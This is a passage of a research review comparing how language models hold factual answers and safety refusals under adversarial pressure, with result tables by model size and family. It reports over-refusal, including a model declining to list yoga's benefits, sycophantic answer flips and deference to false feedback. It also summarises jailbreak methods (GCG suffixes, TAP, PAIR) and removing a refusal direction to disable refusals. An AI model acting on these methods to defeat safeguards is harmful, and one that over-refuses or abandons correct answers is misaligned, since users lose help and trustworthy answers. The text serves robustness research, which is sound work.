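Groups that mix model families may be harder to mislead. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports that, in every setting tested, adding an honest agent from a different model family reduced the number of correct answers that groups abandoned. The count includes only questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly. One possible reason is that agents from different families are less likely to be unsure of the same facts.

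### Comparing sizes within a family

Several of these studies included more than one size of model from the same family or developer. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) provides another useful comparison, though it did not involve an attacker. It tested how reliably models kept answering factual questions correctly as the temperature was raised, which makes their output more random. The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly at temperature zero and asked each one ten times at every step up to a temperature of 2.

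The breaking temperature, t, is the lowest at which the model gets a question right less than half the time. H is the model's uncertainty at temperature zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the Factual Robustness Score is

score = (f + 1)/(f + 2), where f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H/(t + 1).

If H is 0.1 and t is 1, then f is 1.75 and the score is 0.73. A fact that breaks at a temperature of 2 can score at most 0.8, but the researchers gave a score of 1 to any fact that never broke. The average score therefore depends heavily on how many facts never broke.

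The table shows the within-family results from this study, *AdversaRiskQA* and *Injecting Falsehoods*, from the smallest model to the largest. Higher numbers are better.

| Measure | Models | Results |
|---|---|---|
| False premises corrected, counting failed replies as wrong | Qwen3: 4, 30 and 80 billion | 69.3%, 78.2%, 73.3% |
| False premises corrected, counting failed replies as wrong | GPT-OSS: 20 and 120 billion | 71.0%, 71.5% |
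| False premises corrected, without the affected questions | Qwen3: 4, 30 and 80 billion | 85.5%, 87.5%, 94.7% |
| False premises corrected, without the affected questions | GPT-OSS: 20 and 120 billion | 74.9%, 76.8% |
| Correct answers kept when told to answer wrongly | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 14.7%, 58.2% |
| Correct answers kept when told to answer wrongly | Mistral: 7 and 12 billion | 55.0%, 63.6% |
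| Correct answers kept after a false statement | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 69.7%, 82.8% |
| Correct answers kept after a false statement | Mistral: 7 and 12 billion | 49.5%, 56.2% |
| Correct answers kept after an unrelated statement | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 82.3%, 82.6% |
| Correct answers kept after an unrelated statement | Mistral: 7 and 12 billion | 78.1%, 75.5% |
| Factual Robustness Score | Llama 3: 3 and 8 billion | 0.761, 0.812 |
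| Factual Robustness Score | Qwen2.5: 3 and 14 billion | 0.855, 0.935 |

The false statements give the clearest sign that larger models defend facts better. GPT-4o kept as many correct answers after a false statement as after an unrelated one, while GPT-4o mini kept about 13 points fewer after the false one. For Mistral, the gap was about 19 points on the larger model and 29 on the smaller. But OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models, and the Mistral models come from different releases. Release can matter more than size. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters kept 76 percent of its correct answers after a false statement, while a Llama 2 model with 13 billion kept 35 percent.

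The result for false premises depends on how Szelestey and colleagues treated failed replies, such as empty ones or ones that only repeated the prompt. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best in its family when they counted those replies as wrong, but the 80-billion model did best when they removed every affected question for all the models. The published percentages imply that about 225 of the 400 questions remained, and that the larger GPT-OSS model answered only about three more questions correctly than the smaller one. The two larger Qwen3 models use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token, so computation did not increase in proportion to the rise from 30 to 80 billion parameters.

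The Factual Robustness Score was higher for the larger model in both families, although the researchers did not consider the differences between sizes significant. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The score measures how firmly a model holds a fact before any attack, so it is closer to De Marez and colleagues' truth margin than to a test of resistance to attacks.

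Freeman and colleagues tested 1,000 arithmetic attacks of each kind on several sizes of PaLM 2 without adversarial training, and larger models did not appear more robust. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview was much more robust than the smaller o1-mini against an attack that made the models reason less, but OpenAI hasn't published those models' sizes either.

*Battling Misinformation*, *The Illusionist's Prompt* and *Believed but Not Said* did not compare different sizes from one model family, so they did not measure the effect of size. These studies also do not show whether adversarial training protects facts better in larger models, as safety training seems to do for refusals. Freeman and colleagues reported adversarial training for only one size of PaLM 2.

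## Both kinds of robustness measured on the same models

Most studies test either factual answers or refusals, and the two kinds of study rarely use the same models, so differences in their results may come from the models rather than the behaviour under attack. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, avoided this problem by running the same tests of misconceptions, sycophancy and jailbreaks on 26 open chat models with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A company could present a higher score on such a benchmark as progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

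### Correlations with capability

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They collected its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum, the capability score, captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the results. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, and did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

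A higher safety score always means safer behaviour, so a positive correlation means that more capable models behaved more safely. For jailbreaks, the score is the share of attacks that fail.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | +81.2% | +83.1% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about pairs of sentences, with examples chosen because they fooled earlier models | +81.5% | +86.1% |
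| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes that fooled earlier models | +65.5% | +69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks, with stronger changes optimized against early chat models | +45.8% | +48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% | −22.5% |
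| GCG | Harmful requests with an adversarial suffix | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Questions from a user who has stated a view | −66.8% | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA scores rise steeply with capability and compute, while resistance to jailbreaks seems to decline. But with 26 models, a rank correlation must reach about 39 percent in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The correlation between capability and resistance to TAP reaches it, but those for human jailbreaks and GCG do not. For training compute, the correlation must reach about 43 percent, and none of the three jailbreak results is close. The data are therefore weak evidence that more compute made models easier to jailbreak, but better evidence that jailbreak resistance did not improve as TruthfulQA scores did.

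The appendix to *Safetywashing* reports the share of jailbreaks that failed, so its negative correlations mean that more capable models were less resistant. Zaremba and colleagues cite this result with the correct sign, but Panfilov and colleagues cite it as consistent with their own finding that attacks succeed less often on more capable models.

The two studies therefore disagree, and differences in safety training may be one reason. Two of the four most capable models in Ren and colleagues' ranking are Mixtral models, and Panfilov and colleagues mention that earlier researchers chose one of them to write jailbreaks because it had so little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety instructions and used attackers that adapted to each target, whereas Ren and colleagues reused jailbreaks made for other models. Ren and colleagues' study includes the four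 unusually robust Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their curve, but these are around the middle of the capability ranking, so they probably don't explain the negative sign.

Weak models may also have looked safe because they couldn't produce a useful harmful answer. Ren and colleagues ran the same tests on 27 base models, which have had no chat training and so have learned few refusals. Among these, the correlation between capability and safety was −65.5 percent for plain harmful requests and −79.2 percent for human jailbreaks, most likely because better base models write better harmful answers. Among the chat models, the correlation for plain requests was −18.2 percent, so some of the apparent decline may have been there before any attack. The researchers did not limit the jailbreak scores to requests that each model had first refused.

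### The same attacks within two model families

Comparing model sizes within one family removes many of the differences between developers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives HarmBench results for three sizes each of Llama 2 and Qwen, including two of the attack types that Ren and colleagues used. Each figure is the share of 159 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded.

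| Attack | Llama 2: 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Qwen: 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.0%, 0.5%, 0.0% | 7.0%, 9.5%, 8.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | 0.1%, 0.6%, 0.0% | 28.4%, 31.5%, 42.2% |
| GCG suffix made for other models | 16.8%, 13.0%, 15.2% | 48.4%, 46.0%, 36.6% |
| GCG suffix made for each request | 34.5%, 28.0%, 36.0% | 79.5%, 83.5%, not tested |
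| PAIR | 7.5%, 15.0%, 7.5% | 58.0%, 51.5%, 54.5% |

The number of parameters makes little consistent difference to robustness. Among the Qwen models, the largest is the easiest to break with human jailbreaks and the hardest to break with a transferred suffix. The gap between the two families is much wider than the gap between sizes within either family. A correlation across families, like Ren and colleagues', could therefore depend heavily on which developers happened to make the most capable models.

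Their correlations also cover only models from 2023 and early 2024. Even GPT-4o scored far above all of them when the researchers added it to a separate capability ranking. Developers have since changed how they train models to refuse, so we can't infer from these correlations how the models of late 2026 compare.

### Facts against safety, or mild tests against strong ones

The positive correlations come from tests that mostly measure clean accuracy. TruthfulQA and ANLI contain difficult questions, but neither checks whether a model abandons an answer it first got right. AdvGLUE alters ordinary questions to cause mistakes. Scores on the altered questions have a 65.5 percent correlation with capability, almost the same as the 61.7 percent for the originals, so AdvGLUE seems to measure the same general ability as the originals.

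Even for TruthfulQA, the correlation depends on the scoring. When the chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8 percent if the answers were scored only for truth and 72.9 percent if they also had to be informative.

Ren and colleagues found a similar split in image recognition, which involves neither misconceptions nor refusals. More accurate image models did much better on a fixed set of difficult photographs (a correlation of +97.9 percent). They did worse against small pixel changes that an attacker calculated for each model (−41.8 percent). This suggests that the split in language models could come from the strength of the attack rather than from a difference between facts and safety rules. But the second figure comes from adversarially trained models, and that training often improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. The negative correlation may therefore partly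 reflect how strong each model's adversarial training was.

A test of whether models follow simple rules, such as keeping a secret during a game, supports the same conclusion. Capability correlated at 41.6 percent with following the rules in easy cases, but at only 16.1 percent when the user tried to make the model break the rules.

Sycophancy doesn't fit this pattern. It has the most negative correlation in the table, even though the test is fixed and the user applies only mild pressure by stating a view. It doesn't fit a simple division between facts and safety rules either. If sycophancy counts as a failure to defend the truth, scores should have improved with capability, as they did on TruthfulQA. However, the questions, which come from the collection that Perez and colleagues used in 2022, ask about opinions and few have correct answers, so the result is poor evidence about sycophantic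 flips.

Ren and colleagues suggest separating tests of knowledge from tests of behaviour. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise ordinary moral considerations, had an 82.2 percent correlation with capability. For MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games, the correlations were around −50 percent. The researchers warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each new benchmark. Still, it shows that the usual comparison is mismatched, because TruthfulQA mainly tests knowledge and a jailbreak tests behaviour. It would be closer to compare TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model can recognise a harmful request, and a jailbreak with a test of whether the model abandons a correct answer.

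### More time to reason under attack

Zaremba and colleagues varied reasoning time rather than model size, but they used the same kinds of attack on arithmetic and on safety rules, so their results allow a closer comparison. One attack used a language model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. Another filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour.

| Task | How clear is the right behaviour? | Effect of longer reasoning |
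|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with misleading text that the model should ignore | Completely clear | Attack success usually falls towards zero |
| A set of OpenAI's own rules, chosen because they are unambiguous | Clear | Attack success falls |
| 60 forbidden requests combined with 35 known jailbreaks | Fairly clear, since all 60 requests break OpenAI's policy | Robustness rises almost steadily |
| Harmful requests that the attacker can freely reword | Often unclear | Little evidence of improvement |

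The second row matters most for comparing facts with safety rules. Clear rules behaved like arithmetic. If arithmetic were easier to defend because it is factual, clear rules should have behaved like harmful requests, so these results divide tasks by whether they are clear rather than whether they are factual.

Some of the successful attacks on unclear tasks may not have been real failures. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent from the request, but the judge compared the model's answer with the original request, so it could mark a general answer to a harmless question as harmful. In one case, the attacker asked how people had plagiarised academic work in the past, and the judge counted the model's general description of copying and careless paraphrasing as help with wrongdoing. When the prompt contained many examples of compliance, attacks succeeded less than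 5 percent of the time on the original requests and up to 25 percent on versions in the past tense. Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of that difference to ambiguity.

Longer reasoning did help when people carried out the attacks and expert judges reviewed the results. Human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break a content policy at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the three middle levels barely differed. When the researchers reused prompts that had worked at one level, the prompts succeeded 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest. So reasoning can protect real safety policies as well as artificial ones.

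Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time can help a judge apply the law to an unusual case, but it can't fill gaps in the law.

### Misleading examples in the prompt

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, tested models of different sizes on two matched tasks. In one, the model labels a text as safe or unsafe, and in the other it labels a sentence as positive or negative. The prompt contains a few labelled examples, and the attacker reverses some of the labels. The paper defines a model's tolerance as the largest share of reversed labels at which it still answers at least 70 percent of questions correctly. These are the safety task results for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

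| Parameters | Clean accuracy, eight examples | Tolerance, four examples | Tolerance, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 84% | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 97% | 40% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 60% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 98% | 57% | 47% |

Tolerance rises up to 3 billion parameters and then falls. The smallest model starts only 14 points above the 70 percent line, so a smaller drop counts as failure. The measurements are also coarse, since with four examples, reversing one more label changes the share of reversed labels by 25 points. The results are averages over only three runs. The researchers say they reversed at most half of the labels, so the tolerances above 50 percent fall outside their stated range.

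The title refers to a mathematical result about a highly simplified, single-layer model. The researchers prove that the disturbance such a model can tolerate grows at least with the square root of its width, so a model four times as wide can tolerate at least twice as much. The Qwen2.5 models have only two widths by this measure, which is too few to test the formula. The researchers call the experiment a qualitative stress test.

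On the smallest model, reversed labels reduced accuracy 18 times as much on the safety task as on the sentiment task. At the reported rates, reversing half of the labels would lower accuracy by about 16 points on safety and 1 point on sentiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise positive and negative sentences, so the examples had little effect on the sentiment task. With eight examples in the prompt, however, larger models were more sensitive to them on that task. Larger models may learn better from a prompt, even when its examples are wrong.

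Neither task directly tests how well a model defends facts or safety rules. A sentence's sentiment isn't a fact about the world, and labelling a text as unsafe is different from refusing a harmful request.

### False feedback on hate speech

A moderation system may ask a model whether a post is hateful and then show it a reviewer's opinion before the final decision. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer is wrong. The false feedback contradicted the model, proposed a misleading rule, gave a misleading explanation, or combined the rule and the explanation. Tests of sycophantic flips use similar objections, but here the model is judging harm. The table gives accuracy on one collection of social media posts before the feedback and after the most damaging type.

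| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 45.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 43.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 37.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 75.9% | 22.3% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73.0% | 4.2% | 94.3% |

Clean accuracy predicts robustness poorly here. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 are within two points of one another in clean accuracy but differ by up to 26 points under pressure. Testing with only mild pressure would also have missed much of the weakness in some models. A plain contradiction reduced Gemma 4's accuracy by only 5.2 percent, while the combined rule and explanation reduced it by 42.4 percent.

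The same Llama 3.1 model dropped 31.9 percent of its correct answers after an objection in Aamir and Bin Adil's trivia test. On hate speech, it lost 66.9 percent of its accuracy after a plain contradiction. Differences between the tests may explain some of this large apparent advantage for facts. The hate speech feedback came from "a trained human annotator" and named the opposite label, while the trivia objections varied. People also disagree about which posts are hateful, so a model has better reason to defer to a reviewer about a post than to a user about a capital city.

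Some of the models followed correct feedback just as readily. When the reviewer argued for the right label, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 75.9 percent to as much as 97.3 percent. So its changes under attack reflect a general tendency to follow the reviewer rather than a particular weakness in defending a safety rule.

On a second collection of posts, it was much easier to make GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 call a harmless post hateful than to make them call a hateful post harmless. False feedback with both a rule and an explanation reduced their accuracy by an average of 69.7 percent on harmless posts but only 23.1 percent on hateful ones. Llama 3.1 had the opposite weakness on the first collection. A safety test that only tries to make models more permissive would therefore miss many of the mistakes that false feedback causes.

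A model's initial bias can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Suppose half of the posts are hateful, and a small model labels nearly all posts hateful regardless of feedback. It scores about 50 percent both before and after false feedback. A larger model that falls from 80 to 30 percent would look less robust, even though the small model barely distinguished hateful posts from harmless ones. To avoid this, researchers need to score hateful and harmless posts separately and count only the posts that each model labeled correctly at first.

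### Are facts better supported by the training text?

One explanation for a divergence is that models learn well-known facts from more varied text than they learn refusals from. For example, pre-training text includes many statements, in different wordings and languages, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Refusals depend much more on post-training, which uses far fewer examples. If this explanation is right, an attacker who finds an unfamiliar wording should succeed more often against refusals than against well-known facts.

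The sentiment task in *Bigger Is Safer* is consistent with this, because what the small model already knew seems to have protected it from misleading examples. McDonald and colleagues propose a related rule, that extra computation at reasoning time helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. Their evidence comes from models that process images and text, so applying the rule to facts and refusals is an extrapolation.

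Arditi and colleagues provide more direct evidence about how models store refusals. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and took the difference between the averages. They did this for each layer and for several positions in the text, which gave a set of candidate directions in the model's activity, then chose the single direction that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

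When the researchers removed that direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because it might be dangerous. Larger models weren't reliably better protected. When the models ran without the developer's standing instructions, removing the direction succeeded as an attack on 79.9, 61.0 and 62.9 percent of requests for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the rates were 74.8, 74.8 and 79.2 percent.

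A behaviour that depends on one direction could be easier to disable than knowledge spread throughout a model. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals with about 1,500 training examples and little loss of general knowledge, which supports this view. Removing the direction and training the model further both require access to its parameters. But Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes also suppress the refusal direction, so some prompt attacks exploit the same weakness.

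There is no comparable evidence on facts. Refusal is a general behaviour that covers many different requests, so it should be compared with answering truthfully in general, not with knowing one fact. Researchers would need to look for a direction whose removal makes a model give false answers on many subjects but leaves its other abilities intact, then repeat the test across model sizes. They could find that truthfulness is as easy to remove as refusal. The nearest equivalent is Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation direction, but removing it had a limited effect, and it concerns giving in to a user rather than telling the truth.

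Wider support for facts in the training text would also explain why a model of a given size defends facts better than refusals, but it would less easily explain why that gap grows with size. For the gap to grow, larger models would have to gain support for facts faster than for refusals. Ganguli and colleagues' early red-teaming results show that refusals can also improve with size when developers train for them. For common misconceptions, much of the relevant training text supports the wrong answer.

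### Do safety rules conflict with instructions?

Models learn to be helpful and follow instructions, which conflicts with refusing a request. Factual questions usually don't create this conflict, because the true answer is also the helpful one. If this explanation is right, more capable models could even be easier to jailbreak, because they are better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's.

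Facts can also be involved in this kind of conflict. Fastowski and colleagues created one by telling models to answer wrongly, which produced wrong answers more often than giving them a false statement did. Sycophantic flips also involve a conflict, between accuracy and pleasing the user. If conflict explains why refusals are weak, facts should become similarly weak when an attacker sets them against the model's instructions. Some evidence suggests that they do, but no one appears to have measured both kinds of conflict across the sizes of one model family.

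The evidence that unclear boundaries matter is stronger. The models Zaremba and colleagues tested defended clear rules better when they reasoned for longer, but an attacker could still find versions of harmful requests that looked acceptable. Factual tests normally avoid this problem by using questions with short, undisputed answers. A fairer comparison would pair these questions with requests that plainly break a rule, or pair disputed factual claims with ambiguous requests.

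Clear safety rules may not be enough if a model doesn't know them well. That may be why longer reasoning did little to help the open models that Wu and colleagues tested on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues point out that reasoning only helps a model apply rules it already has.

### Do safety rules face stronger attackers?

Safety tests usually apply more pressure than factual tests, and their attackers improve as models do. Safety results also depend on the capability gap between attacker and target and on how much the developer has invested in defences.

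Differences in attack strength could explain much of the apparent divergence in the published results, but not all of it. Zaremba and colleagues used the same kind of adaptive attacker, with the same limit of 25 attempts, on arithmetic and on harmful requests, and longer reasoning still helped much more on arithmetic. Attack strength was similar in the two cases, so the clarity of the task is a better explanation for that gap.

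Stronger attacks on facts often succeed. In Huang and colleagues' group discussions, a single persistent attacker led nearly half of the honest agents to adopt a false answer. Under Howe and colleagues' suffix attacks, models were not consistently more robust on ordinary tasks than on harm-related ones as model size increased.
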